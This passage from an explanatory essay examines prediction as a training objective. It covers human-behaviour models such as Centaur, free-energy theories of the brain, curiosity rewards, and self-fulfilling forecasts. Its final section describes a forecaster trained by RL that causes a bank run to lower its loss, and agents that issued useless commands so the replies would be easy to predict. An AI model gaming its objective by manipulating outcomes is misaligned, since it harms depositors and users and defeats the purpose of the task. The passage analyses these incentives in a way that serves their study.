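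Adding other objectives usually makes a model worse at predicting people. But Centaur also had extra training after its base model, and it predicted people better than Llama by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside that training. The harm therefore comes from what post-training rewards, not from further training itself.

### Predicting a particular person

Researchers often try to simulate individuals by describing them to a language model. Binz and colleagues tested this in Psych-201 by adding each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results when available. The effect on predictions was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was also negligible in studies of development, where age is known to matter. Such descriptions may still help a simulated population give realistic average answers, as earlier studies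 found.

A person's past behaviour is more informative. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people complete up to six of twelve tasks, including slot machines, gambles, estimation and sharing money. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. When predicting slot-machine choices from a different kind of task, the model had a log loss of 0.787, compared with 0.828 for Centaur. This means it typically assigned a probability of 46% to the person's actual choice, compared with 44% for Centaur.

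Some of that gain must come from training on the twelve tasks, because Centaur was not trained on them. Asano and colleagues therefore varied the information in the prompt, and found that the gains depended on including earlier choices by the person being predicted. So a model can learn something about an individual that carries over between tasks, but the improvement so far is modest. On gambles and similar trade-offs, an ordinary base model with 14 billion parameters came close, at 0.735 against 0.720.

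### The same choice by a different process

Good predictions provide little evidence that a model thinks as people do, because different processes can produce the same choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the structure of the two-step spaceship task, without training them on people's choices. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

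Tests of human limits are more direct. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. According to Bowers (2025), a psychologist and critic of the project, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 without a mistake. It could also give accurate answers in one millisecond when asked to, which no person can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a model with human limits wouldn't necessarily explain anything. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) adds that Centaur always performs the same task, completing a story about a person, while the human participants performed 160 different ones.

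Marcel Binz accepted part of this criticism. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind, but he hoped it could serve as a benchmark for theories. His group had already used it that way, looking for product choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple theory got wrong. The theory's errors showed that people blend two rules of thumb instead of switching between them, and the corrected theory fitted the data as well as Centaur did. This is a small success for the extraction claim, because the predictor helped researchers find a theory that people can read.

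The models therefore appear human-like in that they match people's choices on average, especially in familiar experiments. The evidence that they match particular people is weak, and none of these results establishes that they make choices by a similar process.

### When a text is harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that learning from people doesn't limit a model to their abilities, because predicting a text may require working out things that the person who wrote it already knew. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author chose 89 and 97, multiplied them and wrote "8,633 = 89 × 97". The model sees 8,633 first, so it has to factor the number to predict what follows, and factoring is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large. If each prime has 1,024 binary digits,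 a model that can't factor has a prediction loss about 1,000 bits higher on every line than one that can.

Much ordinary text has the same structure. Scientists write down a result after measuring it, but a model has to predict it without making the measurement. To predict which wrong answer a student will give, a model may need both the correct method and the student's misunderstanding of it.

Yudkowsky is right that perfect prediction can require more ability than any author had, but training won't necessarily achieve perfect prediction. A partly correct method of factoring doesn't improve predictions, so a network has no easy way to learn factoring from such a list. It can treat the 1,000 bits as noise and reduce its loss elsewhere, as networks do with pseudorandom strings. A model can also gain much of its useful ability by copying the steps in people's worked solutions, which takes no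 more skill than the writers had.

The ability needed to predict a text also differs from the ability that the output shows:

| Text to continue | Needed for perfect prediction | Shown in the output |
|---|---|---|
| A large product, before its prime factors | Factoring | Factoring |
| A new list of primes and their products | Knowing how such lists look | Multiplication |
| A game by a weak chess player | Knowing which mistakes the player makes | Weak chess |

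In the last case, a model that predicts better also reproduces the players' weak play more accurately. Someone who wants strong play has to ask the model for something other than a likely continuation. The *Transcendence* experiments showed that choosing the most probable move can be enough to beat the recorded players, but this works only when their mistakes are spread over different moves.

### Asking for a wiser person

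In an earlier interview with Patel, Sutskever proposed another way past the ceiling, which is to ask a good enough network what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he argued, a model that understands how people's thoughts and characters lead to their actions should be able to extrapolate.

This is most convincing when the imaginary person combines abilities that real people have separately. Suppose a problem needs 20 skills, and each person has an independent 50% chance of having each one. Only about one person in a million has all 20, yet the data contain many examples of every skill. A model that had learned the skills separately could describe someone with all of them, and might solve problems that almost no real person could.

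The argument that a model can predict a wiser person is less convincing when that person would need an idea nobody has had. Log loss then gives no direct guidance, because the training data contain no such person to check the prediction against. The data do contain many fictional geniuses created by writers of ordinary ability. A novelist can say that a character proved a great theorem without supplying the proof, and a model that predicts novels well will learn to do the same.

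The experiments on simulated people are also a reason for caution. If describing a real person hardly improves predictions of that person's choices, describing an imaginary one may not produce an accurate simulation either. The comparison is imperfect, since age and nationality are less informative about a choice than "exceptionally good at mathematics" is about a proof. Changing a chess network's internal representation of skill did improve its play, but those experiments don't show that it could play better than the best players in its data.

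### What usually follows the question

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that perfect prediction of internet text would not amount to omniscience. As a model improves, its output approaches the distribution of the text it learned from. Suppose a model can compute the answer to an unsolved problem, and someone types "The solution is:". In the text it learned from, the problem is unsolved and people who write such words are usually wrong, so the correct prediction is another failed attempt or a remark about how hard the problem is. Dating the prompt to 2050 doesn't help much, because a page with that date on today's internet is probably fiction.

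Suppose one page in 1,000 with such an opening contains a real solution. A perfect predictor would produce a solution only once in 1,000 attempts, even if it could recognise one. Further training on the same pages would only make a model match that rate more closely.

This is a strong objection to using the likeliest continuation as an answer, but it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky is describing the ability that prediction can require, while Millidge assumes the model has that ability and asks whether its output would show it. Millidge allows that other methods, such as probes, might reach knowledge that a prompt can't. In his example, the model may contain the knowledge, but it is difficult to extract by prompting.

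He also gives an argument against containment. Many different accounts of the world can be consistent with the same text, and even an ideal predictor can't choose between them if no observation tells them apart. Scientists run experiments for this reason. Sutton raises the same problem when he objects that text mostly records what people say, not what would follow from the model's own actions. The missing information can come from new observations but not from more computing power.

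The ceiling therefore depends more on the data than on the objective. As Millidge points out, a model trained to predict the work of superhuman agents could become superhuman itself, but somebody first has to obtain that work. RL can produce such work wherever a grader can recognise a better result, as happened with AlphaGo.

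## Brains, curiosity and predictors that affect what they observe

Log loss measures how well a model predicts the data it receives, but doesn't specify which data the model should look for. If the parcel predictor could turn its camera, it could lower its loss by learning more about the warehouse, or by pointing the camera at a blank wall. Animals also choose much of what they observe, and some neuroscientists think reducing prediction error explains everything animals do.

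### Prediction error as a theory of the brain

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes a version in which higher brain areas predict the activity of lower areas, and the lower areas send back the error. In perception, the brain reduces this error by revising its predictions.

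Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed that action reduces the same error. In his account, reaching for a mug begins with a false prediction that the hand is already holding it. The prediction causes an error, and reflexes move the hand until the error disappears. Friston's free-energy principle generalises this to all living things, which it describes as keeping down their surprise,

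−log p(s | m),

where s is the sensory input and m is the organism's model. This is log loss under another name. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise. The model m includes the organism's body and inherited wiring as well as what it has learned.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses predictive processing to compare people with language models. In its example, which the post calls an oversimplification, a child learns to add partly because adding is the only way to predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". This supports the idea that prediction can teach abstract skills. But the post also describes evolution as an outer process that produced the brain's learning algorithms, and evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for accurate prediction.

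### The dark room

If animals only wanted to predict accurately, they could find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what the organism expects, and most animals expect to be fed and active.

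Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 12% to each of eight kinds of active, well-fed hour, and the remaining 4% to a dark, hungry hour. A life divided equally among the eight active kinds averages 3.1 bits of surprise per hour, compared with 4.6 bits for a life in a dark room, even though nothing in the room changes. Cave animals do stay in the dark, but the probabilities would be different for them.

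The reply works only if the 4% stays fixed. A model trained by log loss would learn from each dark hour, and darkness would soon add almost nothing to its loss. So the expectation of food and activity has to stay the same despite contrary evidence. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) suggests that natural selection can supply such expectations, and gives aversion to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), add that the brain gives some predictions so much weight, or "precision", that it acts to make them true instead of revising them. On their account, goals and predictions aren't essentially different.

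In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone object that explaining behavior by optimistic predictions still relies on desires. Most people might optimistically predict a feast with friends, while an ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation. Each prediction counts as optimistic only because of what the person wants. Sun and Firestone add that people often try to make their own predictions false. Someone who expects to drink too much may ask friends to keep watch, whereas a mind that always acted to fulfil its predictions would drink more.

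A short calculation shows how easily a goal can be rewritten as an expectation. For any reward r(s), define

p(s | m) = e^r(s) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then −log p(s | m) = log Z − r(s), so an agent that keeps these probabilities fixed reduces its surprise exactly by increasing its reward. The parcel arm could be given a fixed expectation that 99% of parcels will land in the right bin, and could act to fulfil it. But a model trained on the operator's log would learn that the figure is 26%. Log loss on the log would never produce the 99%, so somebody, or evolution, has to supply it.

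The simulations in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) show the same dependence. Agents without built-in preferences reach their lowest free energy by matching their environment accurately, while agents with preferences reach it by obtaining the outcomes they prefer. The free-energy principle doesn't support the claim that prediction can replace other objectives, though it may still be a useful way to describe perception and action in the same terms.

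Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 conversation, raises a related worry that the principle can fit almost any behaviour. He imagines camera robots that all reduce surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When they see a pink blob at a football match, one does nothing, another wanders off to find a tartan flag, and a third recognises an elephant and flees. Friston answers that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average surprise in its environment. This explains where the expectations could come from, but it makes the principle less informative about any particular animal until someone discovers what that animal expects.

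Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give a different reply in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that an agent which reduces its prediction error over the long term will leave the dark room, because exploring now improves its later predictions. The agent doesn't need to expect food. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has specified how long the long term is. They add that people replay favourite songs they can already predict, and that a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip with little time left to benefit from what they learn.

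### Signals for reward

Yon and colleagues doubt that one kind of state can serve as both a belief and a desire. If the brain strongly predicts that the hand is on the mug, it has to give less weight to evidence that the hand is still elsewhere. Yet people can watch their hand as it moves and correct its path when something disturbs it. They seem to simultaneously represent where the hand is and where they want it to be.

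Animals also have signals specifically about reward. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys. These neurons fired when the monkeys unexpectedly received juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead, and their activity fell if the juice didn't arrive. This closely matches the error used in temporal-difference learning,

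δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation).

If the juice is worth 1 and ends the trial, δ is 1 when the animal gets juice it didn't expect, 0 when it gets juice it fully expected, and −1 when it fully expected juice and got none.

Reward signals are therefore prediction errors too, and learning from them is a form of prediction. *The Temporal Scaffolding of Sensory Organization* (2025) traces the idea to Robert Rescorla's discovery that conditioning depends on how well a signal predicts what follows, not just on how often the two occur together. But the brain also uses reward errors to decide which actions to repeat. An unexpectedly bright light is evidence that the animal's model of the world was wrong, while unexpected juice is also evidence that the animal should repeat what it just did. For this to work, something in the body has to mark juice, but not bright light, as good.

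Researchers have found that some neurons in mice respond when a stimulus is stronger than expected and others when it is weaker. *Differential modulation of positive and negative prediction errors by stimulus variability* (2025) treats these sensory errors as distinct from reward errors. Yon and colleagues report that people with a drug addiction can expect the drug to be unpleasant and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and that different brain mechanisms underlie "liking" and "wanting". This is hard to explain with a theory that has only one kind of prediction.

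### How the cortex might learn by prediction

The brain has reward signals, but that doesn't settle how much of its knowledge comes from predicting sensory input. *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures* (2026) proposes recurrent predictive learning (RPL), a model of how the cortex might learn from such predictions. One network summarises each video frame, another combines the summaries over time, and a third predicts the summary of the next frame. No part of the model receives labels or rewards.

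The researchers trained RPL on about 5.7 hours of artificial video in which pictures of animals moved around a square. Linear readouts could then identify the animal, its position and its speed almost as well as readouts from a network trained with labels. Given eight frames, the model could continue the movement for another 16 using only its own predictions, though its errors grew slowly. Some of its activity resembled recordings from human visual cortex and monkey prefrontal cortex.

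One of the journal's reviewers noted that the artificial movements were extremely predictable, and expected a model trained on natural scenes to learn what the objects were and ignore how they moved. On real video of mice, readouts from RPL explained only 8% of the variation in movement. The researchers blamed the video, because the mice hardly moved and even a network trained with labels explained only 19%. The reviewer also asked how real neurons could carry out the methods that prevent collapse, in which the model gives every frame the same summary. The researchers suggest some biological mechanisms, such as the balance between excitation and inhibition, but haven't modelled them.

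In a control experiment, the researchers let the model influence its own target by having it predict its own combined state instead of the summary of the next frame. It then learned less about the objects, especially when the video was noisy. They think the network could "make up" a predictable series that had little to do with the video, much as an agent could make its observations predictable by staying in a dark room. Predicting the summary of an actual frame keeps the target dependent on the video.

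Neuroscientists also disagree about how the cortex represents prediction errors. Vasilevskaya and Keller (2026), in *A functional influence based circuit motif*, studied how two groups of neurons in different layers of the cortex influence each other, one thought to signal errors and the other to represent the world. Neither of the two standard versions of predictive processing fully explained the results, and eLife's assessment called this evidence convincing. *Desegregation of neuronal predictive processing* (2026) adds that most experiments train animals on a single association, while natural associations involve many variables and depend on context. The evidence that brains make predictions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular circuit that learns from those predictions.

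### Why curiosity should not reward surprise

An agent that avoids dark rooms by looking for high prediction error has the opposite problem. Suppose the parcel arm can turn its camera towards three things, with these losses in bits per frame:

| Camera view | Loss at first | Loss after an hour of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 |
| Screen showing random static | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unfamiliar machine | 400 | 250 |

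An agent that chooses what it observes can minimise its prediction loss by watching a blank wall. If the agent is instead trained to maximise its prediction error, it should watch TV static forever, although there is nothing there to learn. Researchers call this second problem the noisy TV problem.

Schmidhuber's solution, described in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), is to reward improvement. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps trying to compress it better. Write C(h) for the number of bits needed to store the history h. The curiosity reward is the saving from the latest round of learning:

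reward = C(h) before learning − C(h) after learning.

Only the machine produces a saving. Once the agent understands the machine, the reward disappears and the agent looks for something else. C(h) should include the size of the compressor, because otherwise the agent could earn a reward by memorising the static.

Schmidhuber wrote that traditional unsupervised learning "analyzes and encodes the data but does not choose it". His design adds an RL system that chooses actions it expects to improve the predictor. The reward comes entirely from the predictor's progress, so nobody has to define a task. This is probably the closest an active agent can come to using prediction as its only goal, but it still has to learn a policy as well as a predictor. The reward also doesn't depend on whether what the agent learns is useful, so a robot arm might spend its time studying cardboard texture. Schmidhuber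 accepts that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside.

Other signals can distinguish static from something learnable. An agent can train several predictors and look for situations where they disagree. They will disagree about an unfamiliar machine, but after training on enough static they will all give the same probabilities. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) lists several robot-learning methods based on disagreement or on information gain, which measures how much an observation changes a model's beliefs.

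These signals can be awkward to use on real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) warns that rewarding a robot for its video model's uncertainty can be unstable, because the model needs frequent updates and each one changes the reward. PlayWorld instead has a robot try many different behaviours that its policy can already carry out.

### Predicting where progress will come from

Another limitation of compression progress is that an agent can measure it only after it has learned. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress indicates where more is likely. They define Kʳ(x) as the length of the shortest program that produces data x within r steps of computation. As r increases, this length stays the same or drops, and each drop represents a discovery.

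They prove that expected future progress falls exponentially with the time since the last drop. So an agent with limited computing power should usually continue with data that has recently become easier to compress, and leave data that has not become easier to compress for a long time. The same trend appeared in experiments on three simple kinds of computer, including a cellular automaton. The expected progress also depends strongly on which data one initially assumes to be likely.

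This rule holds on average, but it can fail badly on particular data. For example, a pseudorandom string suddenly becomes almost entirely compressible when someone finds its seed, but an agent following the rule would have given up long before then. The result also concerns ideal programs, so it doesn't yet show that a robot could use the rule to choose what to observe.

### How exploration shapes what a predictor learns

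Two agents can train on the same prediction objective and learn different things because they behave differently. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*. Their simulated agent explored a branching maze of 127 locations, one of which contained a reward. It learned to predict its next location and the probability of reward there. By default it chose the moves with the highest expected information gain. At each exploratory step, it switched with probability p to a reward-seeking mode, which lasted until it reached the reward.

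Agents that only explored learned the maze best, but took a long time to return to the reward. Agents reached the reward fastest when p was between about 0.025 and 0.05. When p was much higher, they learned the maze poorly and often failed to find out where the reward was, so they were worse at reaching it even though it was the goal they pursued most. They kept acting on an incomplete map and rarely saw the evidence that would have corrected it.

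Exploration also made the agents' internal representations more orderly. Movements into and out of the maze formed clearer groups, and the order of activity matched the depth of the maze more closely. All the agents had the same network and loss function, so this is direct evidence that a prediction objective alone doesn't determine what a predictor learns.

The researchers then trained the same model on the recorded paths of mice in a real maze of this shape. Models trained on the paths of mice that had explored widely were also more orderly. This is only an association, because nobody controlled how the mice behaved. The researchers had no recordings of the mice's brains to compare with the model.

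*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports a similar effect for robots. The researchers trained two world models, each on the same 200 expert demonstrations and a different set of 1,000 attempts by a robot policy. One set came from an early version of the policy, whose behavior was more varied, and the other from the final version. The model trained on the early version's attempts predicted new recordings better on both tasks and at every prediction horizon. As with values, accurate prediction depends on the log containing the relevant actions, and a policy that has become good at its task may no longer take them.

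### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can also affect what it observes when other people act on its forecasts. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If depositors see a high number, they withdraw their money, and the bank is more likely to fail:

| Published probability | Actual failure rate | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.68 bits |
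| 10% | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits |

The last three forecasts are all accurate, because the bank fails exactly as often as each one states. But the forecaster gets by far the lowest loss by publishing 99% and causing a bank run.

Let q be the published probability and f(q) the failure rate that results from it. The expected loss is

L(q) = −f(q) log₂ q − (1 − f(q)) log₂(1 − q).

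A forecaster's expected log loss has two sources, the inaccuracy of the forecast and the unpredictability of the outcome. Any forecaster can reduce its loss by being more accurate, but one that influences the outcome can also do so by making the outcome more predictable. The loss doesn't depend on which outcome becomes more likely. If publishing a 1% chance of failure reassured depositors so well that only 1% of banks failed, the loss would again be 0.08 bits. The forecaster in this example causes the run because it has no way of making the bank's survival as certain as its failure.

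Log loss can also discourage useful warnings. Suppose a forecaster tells the parcel arm's operator that there is a 90% chance of a jam. The operator then clears the belt, which lowers the chance to 5%. The forecast's expected loss is 3.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a 50% forecast that also led the operator to clear the belt.

Whether training encourages such influence depends on how the model learns. When a model trains on fixed records, the bank has already failed or survived, so changing the forecast can't change the result. Training pushes q towards the recorded failure rate and gives the model no incentive to cause a run. The model can still cause a run by accident if people later act on its forecasts.

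A company might then collect the new results and retrain the model on them in the same way. If the model published a forecast of 10%, the failure rate would be 10% and retraining would leave the forecast unchanged, even though a forecast of 99% would have a lower loss. This happens because ordinary training ignores the forecast's effect on the results, so it favors a forecast that matches the results it produces over the one with the lowest loss.

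The incentive appears when training takes the effect of the forecast into account. For example, RL could try different forecasts, wait to see what happens to the bank, and reinforce those that ended with a low loss. The slope of the loss then includes an additional term,

f′(q) × log₂((1 − q)/q),

where f′(q) is how fast the failure rate rises with the forecast. This term is negative for forecasts above 50%, so raising them further reduces the loss. Below 50%, the same term favours lower forecasts, which means that the forecaster may have to try 99% before it discovers the advantage. A company could create the same pressure without RL by testing many models on real customers and keeping the one with the best record.

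A language model can't change the old books it learns from, but when it acts as an agent, its commands affect the replies it has to predict. When ECHO gave too much weight to predicting replies, some agents wrote commands whose replies were predictable but useless. This resembles the dark-room problem, but it may have had another cause, because the log-loss term treated the commands as given.

A model's text can also end up in later models' training data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that repeatedly training a model on its own output without careful selection leads to model collapse, in which the output loses the variety of the original data. Each new model may predict its training text more easily because earlier models have made that text more uniform, so its log loss can fall while it learns less about the world.
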